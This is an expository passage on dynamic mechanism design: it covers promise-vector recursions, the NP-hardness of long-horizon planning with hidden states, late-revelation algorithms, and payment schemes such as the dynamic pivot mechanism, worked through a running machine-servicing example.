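Doepke and Townsend compute the recursion by restricting promise vectors to a finite grid and solving one linear program for each pair of vector and report. The variables in each program are the probabilities of each combination of current outcome and new promise vector.

In their own model, the agent also takes actions that the planner cannot see. It has a hidden income, receives a transfer from the planner, and then stores or invests some of its money, which affects its income in the next period. The planner recommends an action, but the agent need not follow it.

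Lies are harder to rule out here because an agent that has lied about its income can respond differently to each combination of transfer and recommendation. With ten possible transfers and two actions, there are twenty combinations and $2^{20}$ plans for responding to them. A program with a separate constraint for each plan soon becomes too large to solve.

Doepke and Townsend instead let the planner set a ceiling on what a liar can get in each situation, a technique they take from Edward Prescott. One set of constraints makes each ceiling hold for every action the liar might take. Another requires the ceilings for a given lie to add up to no more than the planner promises for telling the truth. These constraints are enough without checking whole plans, because the liar's best plan consists of its best action in each situation. They prove that both programs have the same solutions. The following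 figures are for two income levels, ten transfers and ten promise vectors.

| Hidden actions | Variables, listing every plan | Constraints, listing every plan | Variables, with ceilings | Constraints, with ceilings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 1,048,598 | 220 | 63 |
| 10 | 1,000 | more than $10^{100}$ | 1,100 | 1,903 |

The ceilings resemble Phelan and Fernandes's threats, except that a threat sets exactly what a liar gets and a ceiling only limits it. In Zhang and Conitzer's model, the agent only reports, so there are no plans of this kind to list.

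The computation still grows exponentially with the number of states. With $N$ states, a grid of ten values for each promise has $10^N$ points, and each point needs its own linear programs. Doepke and Townsend use only two states in their computed examples.

### Fewer promises than states

Fukushima and Waki show that the planner can sometimes make do with fewer promises. In their model, the hidden state changes on its own, and the planner's choices do not affect it. Suppose the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ has the form

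$$P(s,s')=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\omega_k(s)\,p_k(s'),$$

where the weights $\omega_k(s)$ are non-negative and add up to 1, and each $p_k$ is a probability distribution. One can then imagine that the process first moves from $s$ to one of $K$ intermediate points, with probabilities $\omega_k(s)$, and draws the next state from that point's distribution. The current state affects the future only through the choice of intermediate point.

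Let $\alpha_k$ be the agent's onward utility from point $k$. An agent whose true state was $q$ then expects

$$U(q)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\omega_k(q)\,\alpha_k.$$

The planner can calculate the promise and all the threats from the $K$ numbers $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_K$, however many states there are. If the states are independent, $K=1$ and a single promise is enough. If $K=N$, the method reduces to the formulation of Phelan and Fernandes and saves nothing.

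The same idea applies to the machine, with a separate decomposition for each action. After a service, the machine is good whatever its condition was before, so $K=1$. An operator who lied then has the same future as one who told the truth, so one promise is enough whatever the operator's tastes. After a run, the machine's condition stays the same, so $K=2$.

The plan can track far fewer promises when part of the hidden state is short-lived. For example, a worker's income may have a lasting component that takes ten possible values and a temporary one that takes five. There are fifty states, but only the lasting component affects the future, so ten promises are enough.

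Ten promises are still too many for most computations, so Fukushima and Waki also tried replacing the true process with a simpler one. They started with a lasting income component with 15 possible values and found the closest process for each $K$ from 1 to 4. They then computed the best insurance scheme for each simplified process and compared its payments with those of the best scheme for the true process. To make the exact solution computable, they used only two periods of twenty years each. The table gives the errors in the first period's payments as a percentage of average income.

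| $K$ | Largest error, yearly persistence 0.95 | Average error, yearly persistence 0.95 | Largest error, yearly persistence 0.99 | Average error, yearly persistence 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.3 | 3.2 | 133 | 11.7 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 0.4 | 118 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 0.07 | 104 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.03 | 88 | 1.5 |

When the hidden state has a persistence of 0.95, three or four promises come close to the exact scheme. At 0.99, even four promises can leave an error of 88 percent of average income, although errors that large are rare. The more persistent the state, the more a past lie affects what the agent expects, and the harder it is to summarize those expectations in a few numbers.

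For very persistent states, economists often use another method, the first-order approach. They impose only the constraints against small lies, solve that easier problem, and then check whether the agent could gain from a larger lie. When Fukushima and Waki applied it to the same example, the solution passed the check at 0.95. At 0.99 it failed, but it was still closer to the exact scheme than the four-promise scheme was. The approach requires states that can be ordered along a line, so that some lies count as small, and there is no general way to tell in advance whether the solution will pass the check.

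Deng, Mirrokni and Zuo (2019) study how little a seller has to remember in repeated sales. In *Non-Clairvoyant Dynamic Mechanism Design with Budget Constraints and Beyond*, they describe mechanisms that compress the history into a state with the least possible information about the past, without losing revenue or welfare.

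## Long horizons: what is hard and what makes the problem tractable

A short summary of the past is useful only if the planner can compute a plan based on it. The general linear program grows exponentially with the horizon, and Zhang and Conitzer prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can replace it unless P = NP. When the horizon can be arbitrarily long, even guaranteeing the planner a fraction $7/8+\varepsilon$ of its best value is NP-hard, for any $\varepsilon>0$.

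### Clauses as hidden states

The proof starts from MAX-SAT, a logic problem whose input is a set of variables $x_1,\dots,x_n$, each true or false, and $m$ clauses. A clause is a list of conditions such as "$x_1$ is true" or "$x_4$ is false", and an assignment of truth values satisfies the clause if it makes at least one of the conditions true. The task is to find an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible.

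Zhang and Conitzer turn this into a planning problem with $n$ steps, $m+1$ states and two actions, "true" and "false".

1. Each clause is a state, and the process starts in one of these $m$ states with equal probability. The remaining state means "done".
2. At step $t$ the planner's action sets the variable $x_t$. If this satisfies the clause that the process is in, the planner gets 1 and the process moves to "done".
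3. Otherwise the planner gets 0 and the process stays where it is. In the "done" state the planner always gets 0.
4. The agent's value is 1 minus the planner's.

The agent knows from the start which clause was drawn, but its interests are opposed to the planner's, so the planner can do no better than the best blind plan. A blind plan here is an assignment of $n$ truth values. It earns 1 if it satisfies the drawn clause and 0 if not, so its expected value is the fraction of clauses it satisfies. The best blind plan is therefore an assignment that satisfies the most clauses.

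Take two variables and three clauses: "$x_1$ is true", "$x_1$ is false or $x_2$ is true", and "$x_2$ is false".

| Blind plan | $x_1$ true | $x_1$ false or $x_2$ true | $x_2$ false | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, true | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| true, false | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| false, true | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| false, false | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

In the third row, both actions satisfy the middle clause, but the planner gets only 1 because the first action moves the process to "done". No assignment satisfies all three clauses, so the planner's best value is 2/3. A planner who saw the state would get 1, since each clause can be satisfied on its own.

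The planner would gain nothing here from seeing its own rewards. Until the first reward arrives, it sees only zeros, so it follows a fixed sequence of actions, and after the first reward its actions no longer affect its payoff.

The figure 7/8 comes from a theorem Johan Håstad published in 2001. If every clause has three conditions on different variables, a planner who tosses a fair coin at each step misses a given clause with probability 1/8, and so satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. Håstad showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee 7/8 + ε of the optimum for any constant ε > 0.

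### What the theorem rules out

A mechanism written out in full has an entry for every record, so no algorithm could print one in polynomial time. Zhang and Conitzer point out that their theorem also rules out finding, in polynomial time, a short program that takes the record and the current report and quickly returns an action. In the hard cases, the best mechanism always has a short description, because it is a list of $n$ actions, but that list is hard to find.

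To see why, suppose an algorithm could quickly produce such a program for a near-optimal, incentive compatible mechanism. We could then give the program the same made-up report at every step and record its actions. An agent opposed to the planner could make the same reports but would gain nothing by it, so these actions are worth at least as much to the planner as the mechanism is under honest reports. They therefore form a near-optimal truth assignment, found in polynomial time. If the mechanism randomizes, one run may produce a poor assignment, but repeated runs will find a good one with high probability. The conclusion then depends on the slightly stronger assumption that NP-complete problems have no fast randomized algorithms either.

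The theorem assumes that P ≠ NP, which was still unproven in December 2026. It does not assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger claim about how long certain logic problems take to solve.

### When there are few states

The construction needs one state per clause, so the number of states grows with the size of the problem. It therefore does not cover a machine with only two or three conditions.

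When there are few states, a planner facing an opposed agent can get close to the optimum. Such a planner plans blind, and its belief is a list of $|S|$ probabilities. If it rounds beliefs to a grid of spacing $\delta$, its error is at most proportional to $\delta T^2$, and the number of grid points grows as $(1/\delta)^{|S|-1}$. For a fixed number of states, the work is therefore polynomial in the horizon. A similar method should work for other agents, because the promise vectors of the previous section also have one entry per state. However, rounding the promises may leave the agent a small gain from lying.

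Finding the exact optimum remains hard even with three states. Suppose a machine has a fault in part A or part B, with probability 1/2 each, and the third state is "repaired". At step $i$ the planner treats one of the two parts. If the fault is there, the treatment fails with probability $1/k_i$, where $k_i$ is a given whole number. The planner gets 1 at the end if the machine is repaired, and the agent wants the opposite. The probability that the fault remains is

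$$\frac12\Big(\prod_{i\in A}\frac1{k_i}+\prod_{i\in B}\frac1{k_i}\Big),$$

where $i\in A$ means that the planner treats part A at step $i$. The two products multiply to a fixed number, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. With $k=(2,3,6)$, the planner should use the first two treatments on one part and the third on the other, which leaves the fault with probability 1/6. For a long list, the planner would have to find out whether the numbers can be split into two groups with the same product, and C. T. Ng and co-authors proved in 2010 that this problem is NP-complete.

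### When the state comes out one step late

With many states, the problem needs a different condition to be tractable. Gan and colleagues assume hindsight observability, which means that both parties learn the true state and everything else that happened in a step as soon as the step ends. This would hold for the machine if a technician inspected it at the end of every period and sent the findings to both the planner and the operator. The planner must choose each action before the inspection, so it still needs the operator's report.

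Late revelation removes the difficulty from the three-clause example. The planner first plays "true", which satisfies the clause "$x_1$ is true". If the process started in another clause, the planner learns which one before the second step and sets $x_2$ to satisfy it. The planner now gets 1 instead of 2/3, although the agent's reports are as useless as before.

Revelation lets the planner detect a lie and make the rest of the plan depend on both the true state and the false report. It also means that both parties start the next step with the same information about the machine, so a single promised utility is enough. Without revelation, an operator who called a worn machine good has prospects that the planner cannot see, which is why the planner needed a separate promise for each state.

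Under these conditions, Gan and colleagues compute an exactly incentive-compatible mechanism whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, when the value in each step is between 0 and 1. The running time is polynomial in the size of the model, the horizon and $1/\varepsilon$.

Gan and colleagues' first preprint, from 2023, made a more complicated assumption about conditional independence, which they replaced with late revelation in 2024. The latest version, *Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems: Computing and Learning Optimal History-Dependent Policies*, appeared at NeurIPS in 2025. Its abstract gives the same dependence on $1/\varepsilon$ and does not mention late revelation. Some such condition is still needed, because the unrestricted model includes partially observable planning.

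### Pairs of values

For each state, Gan and colleagues compute a set of pairs, each giving an onward utility for the planner and one for the agent, whereas ordinary backward induction computes a single number. A pair belongs to the set if some continuation of the mechanism produces it when the agent responds optimally.

The set depends only on the time and the last state and action. If two records end in the same state and action, the planner can follow the same continuation after both, and the agent's best response will be the same. So there are $|S|\cdot|A|$ sets per step, even though there are exponentially many records.

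Let $\mathcal V_t(s_p,a_p)$ be the set at step $t$ after state $s_p$ and action $a_p$. After the last step it contains only the pair $(0,0)$. At an earlier step, adapted to an agent who sees the whole state and takes no actions, a pair $(v^P,v^A)$ belongs to the set if the planner can find action probabilities $\pi(\hat s,a)$ and onward pairs $w(s,\hat s,a)=(w^P,w^A)$ that meet three conditions. First, honest reporting produces the pair:

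$$v^i=\sum_s P_{t-1}(s_p,a_p,s)\sum_a\pi(s,a)\big[v^i_t(s,a)+w^i(s,s,a)\big]\qquad\text{for } i=P,A.$$

Second, for all $s$ and $\hat s$, the agent cannot gain by reporting $\hat s$ when the state is $s$:

$$\sum_a\pi(s,a)\big[v^A_t(s,a)+w^A(s,s,a)\big]\ \ge\ \sum_a\pi(\hat s,a)\big[v^A_t(s,a)+w^A(s,\hat s,a)\big].$$

Third, the planner can deliver what it promises, so that $w(s,\hat s,a)\in\mathcal V_{t+1}(s,a)$.

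The onward pair depends on both the true state and the report because the planner will know both by the time it has to deliver that pair. If the agent lies, the planner can always choose the continuation that is worst for the agent. This threat doesn't reduce the planner's payoff, because an honest agent never triggers it.

The conditions contain products of action probabilities and onward values. The planner can treat each product as one variable, as with the frequencies in the general linear program. If linear inequalities describe the set $\mathcal V_{t+1}(s,a)$, they remain linear after this scaling, so the planner can test any pair with a linear program.

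### Late revelation and the machine

For the machine, the sets are small enough to write down. Its condition and the action in period 1 determine its condition in period 2, so the planner knows the period 2 condition after the inspection. If the machine is good, the possible pairs lie on the line from $(3,0)$, for a run, to $(2,1)$, for a service. If it is worn, they lie on the line from $(0,0)$ to $(2,1)$.

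Stepping back to period 1 gives the planner's best value for each number of services that the operator expects on average.

| Operator's expected services | Planner's best value, no revelation | Planner's best value, late revelation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 3.75 | 4 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3/2 | 3.75 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |

In the second row, the planner with late revelation runs the machine in period 1 whatever the operator reports, then services it if the inspection shows it is worn. In the fourth row, the planner services a worn machine twice and runs a good one before servicing it. An operator who reports a good machine as worn gets the first service but not the second, and so gains nothing by misreporting.

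The best value is 4.5 with or without the inspection. The inspection lets the planner deny service in period 2 to an operator who lied to get it in period 1, but the best mechanism without inspection already gives that operator no service in period 2. If the machine starts good with probability 3/4, the late inspection raises the best value from 4.75 to 5. The planner then runs the machine in period 1 whatever the operator reports.

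The inspection also makes the value of 4.5 more dependable. Without it, the operator was indifferent between all reports, and a planner who expected the worst from an indifferent operator could count on only 4. With it, when the operator reports a worn machine, the planner can service the machine in period 1 with probability 0.9, and otherwise service it in period 2 if the report proves true. An honest operator gets one service whether the machine is good or worn. An operator that calls a good machine worn expects only 0.9 services, and one that calls a worn machine good gets none, because the planner runs the machine in both periods. The operator therefore strictly prefers to report honestly, and the planner's value falls only to 4.4. By moving the probability closer to 1, the planner can get as close to 4.5 as it likes.

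### Rounding without creating a reason to lie

Over many steps, the exact sets can become too complicated to store, because each is a convex polygon whose number of corners may keep growing as the computation moves backward. Gan and colleagues therefore replace each polygon with a simpler one inside it.

An ordinary grid would round both values in a pair. Rounding the planner's value loses only a little of it, but rounding the agent's value can break a truth-telling condition that held with equality. So Gan and colleagues cut the polygon along lines where the planner's value is $0,\delta,2\delta$ and so on. On each line they keep the points with the lowest and highest value for the agent. They add the two points where the agent's value is lowest and highest in the whole polygon, and take the smallest convex polygon that contains all the points they kept or added. They find each of these points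 with a linear program.

For every pair in the original polygon, the new one contains a pair with exactly the same value for the agent and at most $\delta$ less for the planner. Because the agent's value is the same, the planner can use the new pair without changing any truth-telling condition. The loss grows by at most $\delta$ per step, so setting $\delta=\varepsilon/T$ keeps the total within $\varepsilon$. Each polygon has $O(T/\delta)$ corners.

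With a spacing of 1, for example, the lines cut the machine's polygon at planner values of 3 and 4. The new polygon has a flat top at 4, where the operator expects between 1/2 and 3/2 services, and the planner loses the corner at 4.5. A spacing of 1/2 puts a line through that corner, so the planner loses nothing.

### Playing forward

The planner computes the mechanism one step at a time, without ever writing it out in full. It starts with the pair in the first polygon that is best for the planner, and solves a linear program for the current action probabilities and the onward pairs. It then receives the report and draws an action from those probabilities. Once the true state is known, the planner looks up the onward pair for that state, report and action, and makes it the target for the next step.

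For the machine, the first target is $(4.5,1)$. If the operator truthfully reports "good", the planner runs the machine and the next target is $(2,1)$, so the planner services the machine next. If the operator truthfully reports "worn", the planner services the machine and the next target is $(3,0)$, so the planner runs the machine next.

At each step, the planner needs only the last state and action and the current target, and it solves one linear program. The hardness theorem rules out such a compact description in the general case.

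Gan and colleagues credit the idea of approximating value sets by polygons to earlier work on stochastic games by Liam MacDermed, Charles Isbell and others. The method also works for any fixed number of agents if the planner accepts approximate incentive compatibility. It is not known whether the method can be made exact for several agents, because slicing along one party's value does not extend to that case.

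### Why both parties have to see it

In the machine example, the operator already sees the state, so only the planner learns from the inspection. In the full model of Gan and colleagues, the agent may also take actions and may see only part of the state. The late revelation of the state must then inform both the planner and the agent.

The reason is again the case of opposed interests. If one party stays uninformed, the other has no reason to tell it anything useful, so the uninformed party has to plan alone with its own noisy signals. That is a partially observable problem and PSPACE-hard, whichever party is uninformed. (If the uninformed party has no signals at all, it faces blind planning, which is NP-complete. Gan and colleagues call this case PSPACE-hard as well, but their zero-sum argument does not show that.)

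When the agent is the uninformed party, a planner who knows everything can still face a hard problem, even though its best policy against an opponent is to say nothing. Gan and colleagues show this with a game in which the agent first chooses between two processes. In one, the planner gets nothing and the agent faces a hard partially observable problem. In the other, the planner can help the agent get any payoff $x$ between 0 and 1 and keeps $1-x$. The planner wants $x$ to be just large enough to attract the agent, so it has to know what the agent could earn in the hard problem.

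Late revelation is a strong assumption, because planners often ask an agent for the state when nobody else can find it out. The assumption suits a machine that a technician can inspect at the end of a shift better than a research project whose progress becomes clear only after five years. If the state were revealed only at the end of the process, a planner who cannot use payments would have no actions left to respond to a lie.

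A policy still needs to remember the past even when little stays hidden. *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making* (Gan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies the reverse problem, where the informed party commits to what it will say and the agent acts. Both see the state, but only the informed party sees an extra piece of information, drawn anew at each step. If its messages cannot depend on earlier steps, finding even a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard when the agent is far-sighted, but the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the agent is myopic. One remedy for the far-sighted case is to threaten to stop giving information as soon as the agent ignores advice. The resulting policy is quick to compute and secures what the informed party would get from an agent that plans ahead but never counts on future advice.

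### Working on the whole game tree

Zhang and Sandholm's algorithm does not need late revelation. It finds an exactly optimal mechanism for several agents, who may also take actions of their own, in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. But this tree contains a separate node for every possible history. Zhang and Sandholm note that unrolling a short decision process into such a tree gives Zhang and Conitzer's linear program as a special case.

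A tree is a reasonable input for a negotiation with a few rounds. But the number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon, so the tree for a long decision process is far larger than the process itself, and the algorithm's running time also grows exponentially.

When agents can lie, the linear program has to track both what happened and what an agent has claimed, so its size is roughly the square of the tree's. If agents can withhold information but cannot lie, its size is almost proportional to the tree's. Zhang and Sandholm also find that the mediator's memory makes the problem easier. If the mediator can use only what the agent it is currently advising has told it, finding the best equilibrium becomes NP-hard in general, even when the tree is given.

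### When actions are hidden instead of states

*Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2024) handles long horizons in a setting where the planner always sees the state but never sees the agent's actions. The agent takes costly actions, and the planner pays it according to the next state. For example, an operator might look after the machine carefully or carelessly, while the planner sees only whether it wears out.

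Here, too, a memoryless policy is both worse and harder to find than one with memory. The planner can get more from the agent by threatening to cut later payments if the process leaves the intended path, but a memoryless policy depends only on the current state, not on how the process got there. Bollini and colleagues prove that finding a memoryless policy within some constant factor of the best memoryless one is NP-hard. If the policy can use memory, they can compute a nearly optimal one in polynomial time.

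Their promise-form policies store one number, the agent's promised utility. The current state and this promise determine the payments, the recommended action, and a new promise for each possible next state. One number is enough because the hidden action affects the future only through the next state, which both parties see. The agent's private knowledge therefore lasts only one step, as it does with late revelation.

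The algorithm allows only promises that are multiples of a small amount and works backward through a table of states and promises. Because of this rounding, the planner keeps each promise only approximately. If every step adds an error of at most $\eta$, the agent may gain up to $2\eta T^2$ by ignoring the recommendations.

Whereas Gan and colleagues avoid this problem by never rounding the agent's value, Bollini and colleagues repair the policy afterward. Suppose the agent can gain at most $\varepsilon$ by disobeying. The planner replaces each payment $p$ with

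$$p'=(1-\sqrt\varepsilon)\,p+\sqrt\varepsilon\,r,$$

where $r$ is the planner's own reward for that outcome. The agent's total is now its old total plus $\sqrt\varepsilon$ times the planner's old profit, $r-p$, summed over all steps. The agent will therefore switch to another course of action only if what it gains, at most $\varepsilon$, outweighs $\sqrt\varepsilon$ times the fall in that profit. The profit can thus fall by at most $\varepsilon/\sqrt\varepsilon=\sqrt\varepsilon$. The planner also gives up a share $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of a profit that is at most $T$, so its total loss is no more than $(T+1)\sqrt\varepsilon$. With ten steps and $\varepsilon=0.0001$, that is 0.11 out of a possible 10.

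The algorithm then replaces each recommendation with the action the agent will take, which makes the policy exactly incentive compatible. The bound holds however the agent breaks ties. The repair works only because the planner can pay the agent a share of the planner's reward, which the planner in the machine example cannot do.

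## Payments and the agent's freedom to leave

So far the machine's planner could reward the operator only with services, and had to provide some that the machine did not need. A planner who can charge for services has another way to get honest reports. But an operator who has to pay may prefer not to take part, so the planner also has to make staying worthwhile.

### Payments in the linear program

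In Zhang and Conitzer's model, $p(h,s)$ is the payment from the agent to the planner after record $h$ and report $s$. A negative value means the planner pays the agent. The payment adds to the planner's onward utility and reduces the agent's. Zhang and Conitzer keep payments separate from actions because treating every possible amount as an action would make the set of actions infinite.

The linear program already multiplies everything by the probability $z(h,s)$ of reaching a record and report, so payments enter in the same form, as $y(h,s)=z(h,s)\,p(h,s)$. The planner now maximizes

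$$\sum_{h,s}\Big[\sum_a v^P_{|h|+1}(s,a)\,x(h,s,a)+c\,y(h,s)\Big],$$

where the sum covers the records and reports that can really occur, and $c$ is what one unit of payment is worth to the planner. For money, $c=1$. If the agent pays in wasted effort, such as filling in a long form, $c$ is 0, or negative if the planner regrets the waste. In the agent's scaled utility, $y(h,s)$ appears with a minus sign. A planner who can charge between $\underline p$ and $\overline p$ adds the constraint $\underline p\,z(h,s)\le y(h,s)\le\overline p\,z(h,s)$.

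If the agent cannot refuse to take part and the planner wants money, the program has no finite solution, because the planner could charge the same fee after every report and raise it without limit without giving the agent a reason to lie. The planner therefore needs a participation constraint, which has two natural versions if the agent gets 0 by leaving.

- The overall constraint, $u_A^M(\emptyset)\ge0$, applies only at the start. The agent decides whether to join before it sees the first state, and then has to stay.
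- The dynamic constraint, $u_A^M(h,s)\ge0$ for every record $h$ and state $s$, applies throughout. The agent can leave at any step, after seeing the current state.

Both constraints are linear in the program's variables. The dynamic constraint must also hold after records that only a lie could have produced, because the program rules out lies by comparing telling the truth with lying once and then staying. An agent that could lie, benefit and leave before being penalized would gain more from the lie than this comparison shows.

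### A price for servicing the machine

Suppose the planner follows the ordinary plan and charges the operator 1 for every service. A service is worth 1 to the operator, so the operator nets 0 whatever it reports and has no reason to lie. The planner gets 5 from the machine, as under full observation, plus, on average, half the price of a service, for a total of 5.5.

No mechanism can do better. Counting both parties' values, a service is worth 2 in period 1 and 3 in period 2. The best joint total is 6 from a good machine and 5 from a worn one, or 5.5 on average, and the operator's share of it cannot be negative. The operator's onward utility is 0 after every record, so the price meets both the dynamic constraint and the overall one.

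The price has to be exactly right. At a price of 0.99, the operator reports "worn" in both periods, and the planner gets 3 from the machine and 1.98 in payments, for a total of 4.98. At 1.01, the operator always reports "good", and the planner gets only 3. Even at the right price, the operator is indifferent between all reports. A planner who expects the operator to break ties in the way that is worst for the planner can still sell the blind plan "service, then run" for 1, which yields 5.

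If the planner can pay the operator but not charge it, the best value stays at 4.5. The planner can now run a good machine twice and pay the operator 1, instead of giving the machine an unneeded service in period 2. But that service also cost the planner 1, so paying the operator instead saves nothing.

The planner's best value can differ between the two participation constraints when the operator has little cash. Suppose the operator can pay at most 1/2 per period and receives no money. Under the overall constraint, the planner can spread the price of a period 1 service over both periods and still get 5.5. Under the dynamic constraint, the operator would take the service, pay the first half and leave. The planner can therefore collect only 1/2 for the service, which leaves the operator of a worn machine with a gain of 1/2. The planner has to offer the operator of a good machine the same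 gain, so its best value falls to 5.

A deposit would solve this problem if the operator could afford one. The planner charges every agent an extra amount at the first step and returns it at the last, whatever the agent reports. The total payment and the incentive to be honest stay the same, but an agent who leaves early forfeits the deposit. With a large enough deposit, the dynamic constraint matters only at the start, when the agent can refuse to join after seeing the first state.

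### When agreement about actions is not enough

That right of refusal can make the planner abandon the ordinary plan even when both parties have the same valuation. Suppose there is a single period with two equally likely states, high and low. Acting is worth 10 to each party in the high state and 1 in the low state, and doing nothing is worth 0. The ordinary plan is to act in both states.

Suppose the planner wants revenue and the agent can leave after seeing the state. If the planner always acts, it has to charge the same fee in both states, because the agent would otherwise report whichever state had the lower fee. An agent in the low state will pay at most 1. The planner gets 5.5 from the action and 1 from the fee, for a total of 6.5.

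The planner does better by acting only when the agent reports the high state, and charging 10 for it. An agent in the low state will not pay 10 for something worth 1, and an agent in the high state gets 0 from either report. The planner collects $10+10$ half the time, for an average of 10. In the low state, it turns down an action that would benefit both parties, because offering that action for a low fee would give the agent in the high state a reason to lie.

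A compromise is worse. If the planner acts in the low state with probability $q$, an agent in the high state can get $9q$ by claiming to be in the low one, so honesty has to pay it at least that much. The planner's total is

$$\tfrac12\,(20-9q)+\tfrac12\,(2q)=10-3.5q,$$

which gives 10 at $q=0$ and 6.5 at $q=1$. The result depends on how common the high state is. If its probability were below 2/11, the planner would do better by always acting for a fee of 1.

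If the agent has to decide whether to take part before it sees the state, the ordinary plan is again the best. The agent expects 5.5 from a plan that always acts, so the planner can charge 5.5 in advance and get 11 in total, which is the whole joint value ($\tfrac12\cdot20+\tfrac12\cdot2=11$). The fee does not depend on the report, so the equivalence with ordinary planning still holds. But in the low state, the agent has paid 5.5 for something worth 1 and would leave if it could get its money back.

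### Charging each agent for its effect on the others

A planner who wants the best joint outcome and does not care who ends up with the money can use payments to give each agent the planner's objective. Athey and Segal's team payment does this by paying each agent the sum of the other agents' utilities, but with $n$ agents it costs the planner $n-1$ times the group's total value.

In *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*, Bergemann and Välimäki (2010) get the same incentives without a subsidy by charging each agent for the loss its presence causes the others. Let $W(\theta)$ be the highest expected total for all agents in state $\theta$, and let $W_{-i}(\theta)$ be the highest expected total for everyone except agent $i$. In each period the planner chooses the action $a^*$ that is best for the whole group. Agent $i$ pays $W_{-i}(\theta)$ minus the expected total the others would get if the planner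 chose $a^*$ now and did what is best for them from the next period on.

For example, three operators share a technician who can do one job per period. The jobs are worth 10, 6 and 2, and each period of delay halves a job's value, so the best order is 10, 6, 2.

| Operator's job | Others' total without this operator, from its turn on | Others' total with this operator, from its turn on | Payment |
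|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $6+1=7$ | $3+0.5=3.5$ | 3.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first operator keeps $10-3.5=6.5$, which is also how much it raises the group's total, from 7 to 13.5. If it understated its value as 5, it would go second. In period 1 terms, its job would then be worth 5 and its payment would be 0.5, leaving it with 4.5. In a single sale it would pay 6, the value of the next-best job, but here it pays less because it only delays the other jobs.

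An agent's report affects its payment only by changing the action, and its expected total payoff from then on always equals its contribution to the group. Lying can only lower the group's total, and the agent bears the whole loss. Bergemann and Välimäki prove that under this payment rule every agent wants to be honest and to stay after every history, and that the planner never has to put in money. The planner also needs less commitment power than a seller who wants revenue, because the plan that is best for the group today remains best tomorrow. It has to guarantee only the current period's payments.

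The planner keeps a surplus, which a group of agents may want to share among themselves. Athey and Segal also have a version of their mechanism in which payments add up to zero. For example, suppose two agents with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 compete for one item, which goes to the higher report. If one agent reports $r$, the other gets the item whenever its own value is above $r$, so its expected value from the item is $(1-r^2)/2$. The mechanism pays the first agent this amount and charges it to the second, then does the same with the roles swapped. With reports of 0.8 and 0.6, the agent with 0.8 gets the item and pays the other $(0.64-0.36)/2=0.14$. An agent with value $\theta$ who reports $r$ expects $\theta r-r^2/2$ plus a constant, so it does best by reporting $r=\theta$.

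In this version, each of two agents can secure its share of the best total whatever the other does, but this is not true in general with three or more agents, as Csóka and Viczián (2026) explain in *Risk-minimizing GUE-implementations of truthful reporting in a Dynamic Social Choice Problem*. In the example with three agents, each expects 0.25 if all are honest. Two of them can cheat the third if the one with the lower value reports 0 and the other reports the square root of its value. This raises their joint expected total from 0.5 to about 0.55 and lowers the honest agent's to about 0.19.

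The Guaranteed Utility Mechanism uses different payments to restore the guarantee for any number of agents. Many payment rules give the same guarantee, and Csóka and Viczián find the ones with the least risk. With three agents, their rule reduces the total variance of the agents' utilities from 0.145 under the balanced payments to 0.032. The payments vary more, with a total variance of 0.265 instead of 0.161, because they compensate the agents who do not get the item.

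### When the planner's value depends on the hidden state

These payments all rely on private values, but the planner's gain or loss from servicing the machine depends on a condition that only the operator knows.

The pivot payment then fails completely. The planner counts as the other member of a two-person group. If the reports are true, running a good machine and servicing a worn one is best both for the planner alone and for the two together. The operator's presence therefore appears not to hurt the planner, so the operator pays nothing under the formula. The operator reports "worn" twice and gets two free services, which puts the planner back at 3. The team payment, as before, would make the operator always report "good".

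A flat price of 1 per service worked because the operator valued a service equally in both conditions. When the values differ, there may be no price that works. Suppose there is one period, with the planner's period 2 values, and servicing a good machine is easier work, so a service is worth 0.8 to the operator when the machine is good and 0.4 when it is worn. Running a good machine still gives the higher joint value (3 instead of 2.8), as does servicing a worn one (2.4 instead of 0). The planner must charge at least 0.8 to stop the operator of a good machine from asking for a service, but at most 0.4 to get the operator of a worn machine to ask. The linear program still finds the best mechanism for the planner, but that mechanism cannot follow the jointly best plan.

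### Revenue and virtual surplus

A planner who wants revenue has to leave the agent some of the gains to keep it honest. In the example with high and low states, acting in the low state created a joint value of 2 but forced the planner to give up 9 in the equally likely high state. The planner can account for this by treating the action as worth $2-9=-7$, which economists call its virtual surplus. The planner can then solve the incentive problem as an ordinary maximization of virtual surplus.

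Pavan and colleagues extend the idea to many periods. Their agent's private information in period $t$ is a single number $\theta_t$, its type, and an agent with a higher type values the planner's actions more. The agent knows $\theta_1$ when it decides whether to join. They add the impulse response $I_t$, which measures how much $\theta_t$ changes when $\theta_1$ changes slightly and all later random shocks stay the same. If types are independent across periods, $I_t$ is zero after the first period, and if the type never changes, $I_t$ is always 1.

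Let $U(\theta_1)$ be the expected total of an honest agent who starts with type $\theta_1$. An agent with a slightly higher type could always copy the reports of one with a slightly lower type, so honesty has to pay it correspondingly more. This gives the envelope formula

$$U'(\theta_1)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t I_t\,\frac{\partial v^A_t(\theta_t,a_t)}{\partial\theta_t}\Big].$$

If $F$ is the distribution function of the first type and $f$ its density, the planner's expected total, including payments, is

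$$\mathbb E\sum_t\Big[v^P_t+v^A_t-\frac{1-F(\theta_1)}{f(\theta_1)}\,I_t\,\frac{\partial v^A_t}{\partial\theta_t}\Big]-U(\underline\theta),$$

where $\underline\theta$ is the lowest type. The fraction compares the share of agents with higher types, who must all get more when the planner acts for type $\theta_1$, with the density of agents at $\theta_1$ itself.

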